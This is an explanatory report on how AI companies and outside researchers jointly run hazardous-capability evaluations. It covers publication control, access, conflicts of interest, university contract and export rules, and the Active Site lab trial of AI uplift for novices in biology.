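# How AI companies and outside researchers evaluate hazardous AI capabilities together: publication, data access, conflicts of interest and independence

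## What these partnerships are for, and the four questions each must settle

Companies that build large AI models test whether the models could help someone cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into the computers that run a hospital. These tests are called hazardous capability evaluations. One example is asking a model to diagnose a failed virus culture. The companies run many of these evaluations themselves, but they also use universities, government laboratories, research non-profits and paid contractors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing reliance on these outsiders.

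The company and the evaluator have reasons to be wary of each other. The company controls the model and has a financial stake in the result. The evaluator may know far more about the hazard, but sees only as much of the model as the company chooses to show. Scientific standards would normally require a full account of what the evaluator did and found, but that account could help an attacker.

### Why companies go outside

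The most obvious reason for these partnerships is expertise. Only someone who has grown viruses can say whether a chatbot's advice on growing them would work, and even specialists know only a narrow part of the field. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight companies' biology testing, cites a set of virology questions on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% within their own sub-fields. A software company with a few biologists on staff would struggle to write such questions, let alone mark the answers. Chemistry and computer security have equally narrow specialisms.

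Some questions also need a laboratory. A written test cannot show whether a novice with a chatbot could keep a cell culture alive. Ho and Berg thought physical trials would probably be necessary to answer sceptics who see hands-on skill as the real obstacle to a bioweapon. Such trials require suitable rooms, trained supervisors and, for some materials, a licence. Universities and public laboratories already have these.

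Another purpose of these partnerships is to make safety claims more credible. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has to delay the release or pay for more protection, so it has an incentive not to look very hard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. It also points to tests that British and American government institutes ran before models were released, which found problems the developers then fixed. The companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), expects outside assessment to build confidence in safety claims. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.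 The company says an outsider with deep access can examine that material and publish a conclusion about it.

Unlike the first two benefits, this last one depends on the outside researcher's freedom to publish. A virologist's advice is useful to the company whatever the contract says, but the virologist's public endorsement is useful to everyone else only if the virologist could have published the opposite conclusion.

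### What the tests are

Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The virology questions above make up the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio that asks a model to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and in mid-2025 Ho and Berg found that they made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is much harder to interpret, because answering questions about a procedure is not the same as carrying it out, and by mid-2025 models had overtaken human experts on most public benchmarks.

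An uplift study comes closer to what people worry about, because it compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4, a model it released in 2025, on planning how to acquire a bioweapon. It calculated uplift by dividing the score with the model by the score with the internet alone. Ho and Berg noticed that the published internet-only score was 25%, while the company's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold uplift, which would seem to require a score of 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they can, because Anthropic had published neither the marking scheme nor the range of possible scores.

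The results of both kinds of test depend on whether the model's safeguards are on. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and classifiers that stop a model from giving hazardous help, such as a classifier that cuts off an answer about culturing a dangerous virus. Evaluators test with safeguards on to learn how the product behaves, and with them off to learn what the underlying model could do for someone who got around them.

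A benchmark can also become unreliable if its questions reach the developer, who may train on them, deliberately or by accident. To check whether scores on the shared questions can be trusted, the evaluator can use a held-out set, which is a group of questions kept from the developer. Suppose an evaluator shares 200 questions and withholds 100 of the same difficulty. If the model gets 80% of the shared questions right but only 50% of the withheld ones, the higher score probably reflects exposure to the questions rather than skill.

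An information hazard is true information that could enable harm if it spreads. Examples include a working method for getting past a model's safeguards and a list of the weapon-making steps that a model explains correctly. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends transparency by default, with enough detail for others to repeat the work where feasible. It also allows evaluators to hold back chemical, biological and cyber datasets to prevent misuse and to keep the questions out of training data. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the piece calls this "selective disclosure". Managed access is a middle course in which only vetted applicants get the data or tools, on stated terms.

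Hazard can be a sound reason for withholding information, but companies can also use it as an excuse. Ho and Berg accepted that it explains some of the gaps in company reports, but not all of them. Disclosing the range of possible scores on a test, or the identity of the people who tried to break the model, would not help a terrorist.

### Who the evaluators are

A university group can offer specialists whose salaries do not come from the company and who build their careers by publishing. Many universities also refuse contracts that let a sponsor suppress results. But a university group cannot easily promise speed or secrecy. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a university's legal review of the agreement can take longer than that. Secrecy is difficult because students on a project need work they can show to examiners.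 Pure university arrangements are less common than the term "academic partners" might suggest. Many of the best-documented evaluators are non-profits that work with university staff, and a university's rules on sponsored research may not bind a non-profit.

Government laboratories have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and a budget that does not depend on AI companies. They may also have information about real weapons programmes that no one else may lawfully see. However, some of their findings may become classified, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to match the pace of the industry. Government laboratories also cannot guarantee that they will stay independent of politics. In November 2026, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation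 and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office.

Research non-profits sit between the two. METR, which assesses risks from the most capable models, is funded by donations and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It can move quickly and keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Unreleased models are at the most restricted end, where only the researchers directly involved know which company they are dealing with, and they use codenames. But a non-profit has no legal power to demand a model, so its work ends if the company stops cooperating.

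Contractors bring staff and accept binding terms, and the company pays them. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is a current example. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. A contractor that promises to be honest may still be influenced by the prospect of another contract. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

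None of the four types is independent just because of its type, so independence depends largely on the terms of each arrangement. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, find that companies control those terms whether they invite an evaluator in or pay for one. Brundage and colleagues add that the contracts are usually confidential and written case by case, so an outsider has to ask about each arrangement separately.

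### Publication: who can delay, redact or block, and on what grounds?

Publication control is any power to do these things, whoever holds it. The mildest form is pre-publication review limited to stated grounds, such as trade secrets or hazard. The most extreme form is a veto with no stated grounds.

Two METR reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published about two weeks apart, show how much the wording of review terms matters. They concern risks other than weapons, but they state their terms openly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, November 2026), Anthropic could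 redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers see only the published reviews and can't tell whether the company blocked others. The November terms do much to solve this, because readers at least learn that something was cut. But the terms still leave the company wide discretion, since an evaluator with deep access will have drawn much of its evidence from non-public information.

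Companies can also interpret their stated grounds for restricting publication broadly. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI seeking significant control over what evaluators publish, for fear of losing trade secrets, although both had publicly promised evaluators editorial freedom the month before. One of Reuters' sources said that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to explain a risk. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarised the companies' replies, which differ on this point. Anthropic keeps a right to review and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI did not want to approve whole reports, but it usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when the cuts are large.

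### Access: which model, with or without safeguards, for how long, and who holds the test items?

A result applies to the version of the model that the evaluator tested. If the company trains the model further before release, an earlier finding of "no serious ability" may no longer hold. Similarly, an evaluator who tests only the version with safeguards and gets refusals has learned little about what the model can do without them. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards can hide the upper limit of a model's abilities.

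Evaluators' access to a model varies in depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and retrain the whole system. Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives a careless or dishonest one more to leak. The time evaluators get before release also varies widely, from none to more than 20 business days. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

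Who holds the test questions matters because a developer that has them can train on them. A company may also refuse access partway through an evaluation. For these cases, Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Otherwise a company could do better by withholding a model than by letting someone test it.

### Conflicts: who pays, what else does the evaluator get, and what is disclosed?

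Fees are an easy conflict of interest to spot, but other benefits can create one too. METR runs on donations, yet companies have given it model access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research. An evaluator might reasonably fear losing such benefits if it publishes something unwelcome. Owning shares can also create a conflict. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess, and Kalkar and colleagues endorse a standard that extends this to individuals, who should step aside if they or their immediate family hold any. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling a company advice on how to fix the problems they find.

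Conflicts of interest that come from friendship or a shared outlook are harder to cover in a policy. Kalkar and colleagues cite evidence that evaluators and company staff often move in the same professional and social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways. Disclosure does not remove these or any other conflicts, but it lets readers allow for them if it is published with the results rather than months later.

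### Independence: who chooses the method, who writes the conclusions, and who can end the work?

An evaluator with no financial tie to the company can still have little independence. If the company chooses the questions, the evaluator can honestly report the results of a test that could not have found a problem. Company comments on a draft are less worrying. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and clarity after feedback from Anthropic, as any careful author would. Independence depends on who makes the final decision when the evaluator and the company disagree.

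The power to end the work probably gets less attention than it should. Most outside testing is voluntary, so a company can usually stop it when the early results look bad. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends fixing access rights before a review begins, so that a developer cannot narrow them once the evaluator follows up a worrying finding. It also recommends legal protection for evaluators. Evaluators who expect to be sued for reporting bad news may also end the work.

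### What university committees already review

University ethics boards for human subjects review studies that involve people, such as the volunteers in an uplift study, before the research starts. They check that participants give informed consent, that the risks to them are reasonable and that their data stay private. In the United States, federal rules tell these boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks they weigh, so their review does not settle the publication question.

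A biosafety committee reviews laboratory work with engineered genetic material and, at many institutions, with dangerous organisms. It asks whether the rooms, equipment and training will keep the material contained and the staff safe.

Neither is set up to judge whether results are safe to publish. Governments have created a separate review for some dual-use research in biology, which is legitimate research whose results or methods someone could also use to cause harm. For most evaluations of AI models, the contract determines who decides whether to publish.

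## University research contracts and the freedom to publish

American universities set their rules on how much control sponsors have over publication long before anyone tested chatbots for hazardous knowledge. Drug companies and the Defense Department had wanted a say over what professors published, and many research universities compromised by letting sponsors delay a paper for a few months but not block it. An AI company that funds an evaluation through an ordinary research contract has to accept that compromise, but it can also support university work in ways that the compromise barely covers.

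### Gifts, contracts, consulting and free access

A gift gives the company the least control over publication. The company supports a laboratory or a general field and is owed no particular piece of work, so it has no draft to review. A professor who hopes for another gift may still soften criticism of the company. Donors can also stay anonymous. Stanford's *Openness in Research* (1969, last revised in 2016) forbids contracts and grants that stop the university from disclosing the sponsor, the general nature of the inquiry or the results, but it makes an exception for anonymous gifts that do not call for "specified lines of inquiry".

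A sponsored research agreement is a contract between a company and a university, with a budget, dates and a statement of the work. MIT's *Developing Industry-Sponsored Research Agreements* (2022), a staff presentation, explains that the professor directs the research and promises no particular result, and that the agreement protects the right to publish. MIT does not allow work for hire, in which a company pays someone to complete a task it has already defined, such as designing and building a website.

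A company that orders 500 virology questions to its own specification is arguably closer to buying a website than to funding research. Universities treat such orders differently. In *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 66*, a memo to University of California contract officers, Mears (1996) summarised a policy that lets senior officials waive the usual publication rule when the sponsor is buying a "deliverable", such as a manual or film. So MIT might turn the order down, while a University of California campus could accept it and let the company keep the questions private.

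A professor who consults for a company signs the contract personally. The university usually isn't a party to it, and the secrecy terms are whatever the professor agreed to. A virologist who tests a model as a consultant could learn something alarming and have no right to publish it. Universities often regulate consulting by asking for disclosure. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), an MIT faculty committee's report on openness, describes MIT's rule. Professors and students who consult for a company that also sponsors their research must disclose this before MIT accepts the research contract.

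Free access to a model sometimes requires no negotiation. A researcher who uses the public version accepts the same terms of use as any customer. Those terms do not normally entitle the company to read a paper before publication, though it can close the account of a researcher it considers troublesome. Access to an unreleased model usually requires a promise of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with university rules. Stanford treats a project as secret if it needs confidential data so central that a colleague without access to them could not participate fully in the "intellectually significant portions". An unreleased model would seem to count as such data when the project's purpose is to test it.

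MIT's guidelines, as Chan and colleagues describe them, prohibit individual nondisclosure agreements for students and any project in which students need company-confidential information to participate. MIT's *Engagement Principles* sometimes allow researchers to accept confidentiality to get proprietary data that a company would otherwise withhold. Together, these rules seem to let a professor test an unreleased model but make the professor's students wait for the public release.

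### How long a sponsor may hold a paper

Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, had signed a contract that barred her from publishing a drug company's study without the company's permission. The company used the contract to suppress her paper, which the *Journal of the American Medical Association* was going to publish. The findings would probably have hurt the company financially. University lawyers advised that contesting the contract could harm both Dong and the university. In 1996 the California legislature passed the resolution that Mears circulated, which urged the state's public universities and colleges to stop agreeing to such "gag clauses".

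The resolution is only advisory, and it has two exceptions. The first covers proprietary information whose release would reduce the commercial value of the sponsor's research, but only if the research does not affect public health or welfare. A test of whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen clearly affects public health, so an AI company that wanted to veto publication of such a test would have to rely on the second exception, which is for national security.

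University policies allow limited delays to publication. Stanford accepts a delay "not to exceed 90 days" for patents or for the sponsor to review and comment on the manuscript, but only if there is no reason to expect, when the project begins, that the sponsor will try to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes. The University of California's limit is "normally" 60 to 90 days, according to the summary that Mears attached. MIT gives a company 30 to 60 days to look for patentable material or an accidental release of its confidential information. A patent filing can add another 30 to 60 days, up to 90 in all, and MIT may grant 30 more. MIT does not allow companies "a right of approval over the content of published research results". Harvard gives the sponsor 30 days and, when necessary, another 30. The sponsor may comment but may not demand changes unilaterally.

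The two main grounds for delaying publication, filing patents and protecting confidential information, are narrow, and neither needs much time. In most countries an inventor who discloses an invention before applying for a patent loses the right to one, so the sponsor needs the paper held only until its lawyers have filed. Checking for confidential information takes only as long as reading the draft.

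The freedom to publish an AI evaluation, however, depends heavily on what counts as confidential. Guidance from UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies, records industry's view that research results may depend on or derive from a company's confidential information, and that the company keeps control over disclosing that information. Read broadly, this would make even an unreleased model's score confidential, giving the company the veto over publication that the university had refused to give it.

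Universities have some defences against this. Under a template agreement from the Massachusetts eHealth Institute (2022), information counts as the sponsor's confidential information only if the university has accepted it as such in writing. Stanford requires whoever supplied the information to identify the exact sentences that disclose it, and to promise not to obstruct the paper for any other reason. The University of California excludes from its definition of confidential information anything that was already public or that it already knew. A university is in a much stronger position if it settles these definitions before the work starts than if it argues about them after the paper is finished.

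### The fundamental research exclusion

American universities also have a legal reason to refuse a sponsor's veto. US export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology and software abroad. MIT (2025) explains in its export compliance plan that showing restricted technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. A laboratory with students from a dozen countries could hardly function if the rules covered all its results, but the fundamental research exclusion exempts most of those results.

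The policy behind it dates from 1985, when the White House issued National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in response to fears that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology through universities. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the leakage. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". Federal agencies that wanted to control such work had to classify it, and they should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. Unclassified work was to stay unrestricted unless a statute provided otherwise.

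Agencies did not always follow the directive. The Association of American Universities and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR) set up a task force of 20 institutions, which analysed 138 cases in which awards contained restrictive language about publication or foreign nationals. Of these, 105 involved proposed limits on publication. The directive covers only federally funded research, so it does not directly apply to a contract with an AI company.

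Export rules apply to university research contracts. However, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research, under section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations. The exclusion covers results that the researchers intend to publish and are free to publish, whoever paid for the work. A sponsor may review a draft without endangering the exclusion if it does so solely to protect patent rights and the delay is temporary, or solely to make sure that the researchers have not inadvertently revealed proprietary information it gave them.

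*Licenses and Exclusions*, guidance from the University of Tennessee at Martin, warns that a clause giving the sponsor a right to approve publications destroys the exclusion. It adds that a "side deal" between a professor and a sponsor may do the same, even if the written contract never mentions it. A professor who assures a contact at an AI company that nothing will be published without the company's agreement may therefore create a legal problem for the whole university.

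Research that loses the exclusion is still legal, and much of it may need no licence. But the university has to check whether any of the results contain controlled technology, and it may need a licence before some foreign students or staff can see them. If it does, it has to keep those people away from the relevant files and meetings until it has the licence. In a fact sheet for new faculty, MIT (2025) lists fines among the penalties for violations, and prison for intentional ones.

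The exclusion also covers only the results of the research. If a company lends a team controlled technology, that technology stays under the export rules even when the team is free to publish everything it finds.

### An invented benchmark, finished on 1 March

Suppose an AI company pays a university team to write a benchmark of 500 questions on hazardous biology. The team includes a postdoctoral researcher who is in the country on a visa. On 1 March, the team finishes the benchmark and a paper reporting that the company's model answered 71% of the questions correctly. Forty of the questions contain enough practical detail to help an attacker.

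The contract gives the company 60 days to review the paper. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* policy sets the same limit for comments and for checking that a paper does not disclose proprietary data. The team sends everything to the company on 1 March, so the review ends on 30 April. On 20 March the company points out that six questions quote an internal document about its safeguards, and the team rewrites them. On 15 April the company complains that the 71% score will alarm its customers and asks the team to wait until the autumn, but the contract gives it no right to insist. The company could have had another 30 days, until 30 May, if it had found something to patent. It has not, so the team publishes on 1 May. The postdoc has worked on all 500 questions, because the team was free from the start to publish the results.

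Now suppose the contract says that the team may publish only with the company's written approval. The team again sends the paper on 1 March. The company has no deadline for replying, and by 30 April the team has heard nothing. On 1 June the company releases its model and announces, truthfully, that university scientists have tested it. In September it approves a version of the paper without the score.

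The postdoc's problem began when the university signed this second contract, well before 1 March. Researchers who accept such a restriction are not doing fundamental research as the regulation defines it. If any of the questions contain controlled technology, the university may have needed a licence before the postdoc could read them. The exclusion applies again once every restriction has ended, but that may not excuse what the team shared before then. A university with rules like Stanford's or MIT's would have refused to sign, but a non-profit without such rules might have accepted, even if the same scientists were to do the work.

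### Results that should stay closed

The 60-day contract does not require anyone to consider the forty dangerous questions. The company reviews the paper for patents and for its own secrets, and the university's lawyers have ensured that the team can publish. The team could post all 500 questions on 1 May and still comply with the contract and the university's openness policy. These rules are meant to protect openness, and they offer very little help with results that should not be made public.

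The company could ask for the right to remove hazardous material, but universities have reasons to refuse. Chan and colleagues recommended that MIT continue to refuse any sponsor's request to check results for "sensitive" information, because the word had no consistent definition. *Security versus Openness*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that officials could apply a vague label such as "sensitive but not classified" much more widely than the risk warrants. A company embarrassed by a 71% score would have a motive to call the paper sensitive. Section 734.8 also doesn't include hazard among the grounds for a sponsor's review, so if a clause let the company remove dangerous questions, the university could lose the exclusion even if the company acted in good faith.

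The team could decide for itself to hold back the forty questions. But according to a note in section 734.8 of the export rules, results can become subject to those rules once researchers or their institution decide to restrict them. By being careful, the team would remove the protection from the questions most likely to contain controlled technology, some of which the postdoc may have written.

Another note offers a partial workaround. If researchers voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review, the regulation treats it as intended for publication when they release it in line with that review. The note does not specify which office would review a set of biology questions or a deadline for its response.

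University policies allow some delay for safety reasons. MIT's *Holds and restrictions on thesis publication* lets a student request a hold of up to 90 days if the student thinks the thesis would endanger someone and rewriting cannot fix the problem. The vice president for research can extend the hold. Stanford's dean of research can approve longer delays than usual if they serve the research, but the arrangement must still let the investigator publish within a defined period. Such limits work well for patents, because the delay is only needed until the application is filed, but a dangerous protocol is still just as dangerous when the delay ends.

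MIT's research policy goes further than most in recognising that, in a very few cases, immediate distribution of results "would not be in the best interests of society". The provost may approve an exception, but only for work that is vital to MIT's role as an educational institution, and only if the national interest clearly requires it. Chan and colleagues reported that provosts approved no exceptions between 1975 and 2002. The policy contains no method for judging how dangerous a result is.

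Universities can reply that they do not need one, because they can refuse the work or send it elsewhere. MIT's policy is to decline or discontinue research that cannot meet its terms or, where appropriate, to propose it for a site off campus. The obvious site is Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the federal government and which does classified research. The export rules are less strict for laboratories of this kind, because their own scientists' work still counts as intended for publication when it goes through the laboratory's system for controlling release.

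Moving the work has drawbacks, though. According to MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory*, research at the laboratory is open only to US citizens and other authorised US persons, which can exclude students and postdocs. In 2002, Lincoln's contract required the laboratory to get government approval before releasing any information to the public, classified or not. Chan and colleagues warned that working with Lincoln staff could bring a professor's own papers under Defense Department review.

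Berkeley Lab's *Do I need a license to allow foreign national access* says that the lab's director can authorise funding that limits publication, but that these limits typically protect commercial intellectual property and do not address national security.

Refusing or moving the work makes most sense for research that has to be entirely secret, such as weapon design, but most of a hazard evaluation doesn't have to be. In the example, the method, the score and 460 of the questions are safe to publish. If the university sent the whole project to a closed laboratory because of the other 40 questions, the public might never learn the score, which is the result it most needs and the company would most like to hide. If the university refused the project, the company could take it to a contractor more willing to accept a veto over publication.

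Dividing the project may be a better answer. Chan and colleagues expected some professors to do the classified part of their research at Lincoln and the rest on campus. A team could likewise publish the paper and the safe questions from the university and leave the dangerous questions with a laboratory that can keep them secure. Someone would still have to decide which questions were dangerous, and an ordinary research contract does not specify who.

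## The Active Site laboratory trial: industry funding and a board that authorised publication

A ten-person advisory board decided whether the results of a large laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 were safe to publish. Two of its members represented organisations that had funded the trial, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body.

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial. Its executive director, Joe Torres, had worked on antivirals there before turning to AI, according to a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The other senior author, Luca Righetti, works at METR. None of the authors gave a university affiliation, so university publication rules neither protected nor restricted them.

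### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people recruited from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

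Participants attempted five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together these model a viral reverse genetics workflow, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. They gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol or technical help. Participants also had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

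The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including two that came out during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, which presumably required the companies' cooperation. All the models were already on sale, so no launch depended on the result.

### A result with wide margins

Only nine people completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four had AI (5.2% of the AI group) and five did not (6.6% of the group without AI). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the AI group about three times in four. The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

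| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

The biggest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. It did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked across the four tasks after micropipetting.

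Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues added an analysis they had not planned, pooling the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An increase was a good deal more likely than a decrease, but AI could have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

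The main comparison could easily have missed a real effect, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. They had planned for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At the success rate they actually saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (an odds ratio of 2), which would have been a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make an enormous difference to novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

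The trial was still a big advance on earlier laboratory studies, including a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which each had ten participants or fewer. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, counts it among the two most rigorous attempts yet to gather empirical evidence on this risk. The other was a computer-based study of novices, which found large gains from AI.

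### What the forecasters expected

Active Site also arranged for outsiders to predict the result before they could know it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. The superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

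If the Forum had wanted a reassuring headline, funding this trial would have been a risky way to get one. The typical expert had predicted that AI would help a lot, and the researchers had assumed the same in their planning figures.

Parry and colleagues had also asked the forecasters in the survey for the probability that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also gave estimates for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and their median was 0.7%. They evidently thought the trial measured something relevant to the danger,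 but only one part of it.

### Who paid, and who sat on the board

The Frontier Model Forum, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, paid for the trial. In an essay for METR, Righetti put the cost at $1.9 million and estimated that the work had taken four people more than a year. This was a large project for the Forum, whose operating revenue in fiscal year 2025 was $3 million, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Hong and colleagues do not break down the cost by funder.

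Pooled funding has some advantages here, since no company was paying for a verdict on its own model. Participants could also switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial produced no separate score that a company might want to hide or advertise. But executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make up the Forum's board, and all six companies would prefer a finding that AI does not help amateurs make viruses. Hong and colleagues thank staff from the same six companies for help with design and operations. Even the Packard Foundation has a connection, because it supports the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum manages and four of the companies helped to fund.

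The authors name the funders, the ten advisers and the company staff who helped, and they state that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board. They don't say which advisers were the representatives, or explain in the acknowledgements that the Forum's members include the companies whose models were tested.

The authors declare no competing interests. That could be accurate in the narrow sense that none of them works for an AI company or owns shares in one, but a reader who checked only the declaration would underestimate the industry's ties to the work. A stricter declaration might also have mentioned that METR, where Righetti works, gets free use of the companies' models.

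The board included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. It advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over design or implementation. That assurance does not cover publication, the one matter on which the board had the final say.

The two funders' power over publication depended on how the board made decisions. With two of the ten seats, they would have had little influence under majority voting, but either could have blocked the paper alone if the board required unanimity. Hong and colleagues don't describe the voting rule or say whether the funders' representatives left the room when the board discussed publication. It is also unclear how long the board took and whether it asked for cuts. The paper came out 180 days after the last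 session, twice as long as Stanford normally lets a sponsor hold a manuscript, but much of that time must have been spent on analysis and writing.

The Frontier Model Forum had described the board rather differently in advance. In *Latest from the FMF*, it announced that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review all the results, and that this review would determine whether and when to release them. It did not mention that the funders would have seats on the board. The Forum's *Publications* page dates the announcement to 13 June 2025, about two weeks before the first session.

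Perhaps the Forum meant that the board would be independent of the researchers. That independence is valuable too, because a team that has spent a year on a study badly wants to publish it and may underrate the hazard. But most readers would take "independent" to mean independent of the AI companies as well, and a board with a seat for the companies' own body is not.

A university with rules like MIT's would have had trouble accepting these terms. But unlike the university contracts, the board at least provided people who understood the biology and whose job was to ask whether the results were safe to publish.

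### What blinding and registration protect

The trial's methods made the result hard to manipulate. The researchers registered their main outcome before participants started, so they could not later pick whichever comparison looked best. The statistician drew the group assignments using a public source of random numbers, so others can check the assignments for tampering. Two coordinators collected the samples, and the staff who measured them and analysed the data did not know who had used AI. Advarra, an outside ethics board, approved the protocol and every amendment to it.

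The blinding mattered because the researchers changed some of their rules during the study. After the last session they lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had concluded that the original was unrealistic with the materials provided. They also replaced their main statistical test with one better suited to very small numbers. They made both changes before unblinding, when nobody analysing the data could tell which group would benefit. A lower pass mark could only add successes to compare, so the change is hard to see as an attempt to hide an effect.

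None of this helps if the trial tests the wrong thing. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI help for experts matters more than help for novices and will become dangerous sooner. Righetti also wants trials with expert teams, but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define. Given what the forecasters expected, it seems unlikely that the Frontier Model Forum chose novices to get a reassuring result. But it advised on the design, and there is no public account of what it asked for.

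Other choices may have made the models look weaker than they were. Four hours of training is not much, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

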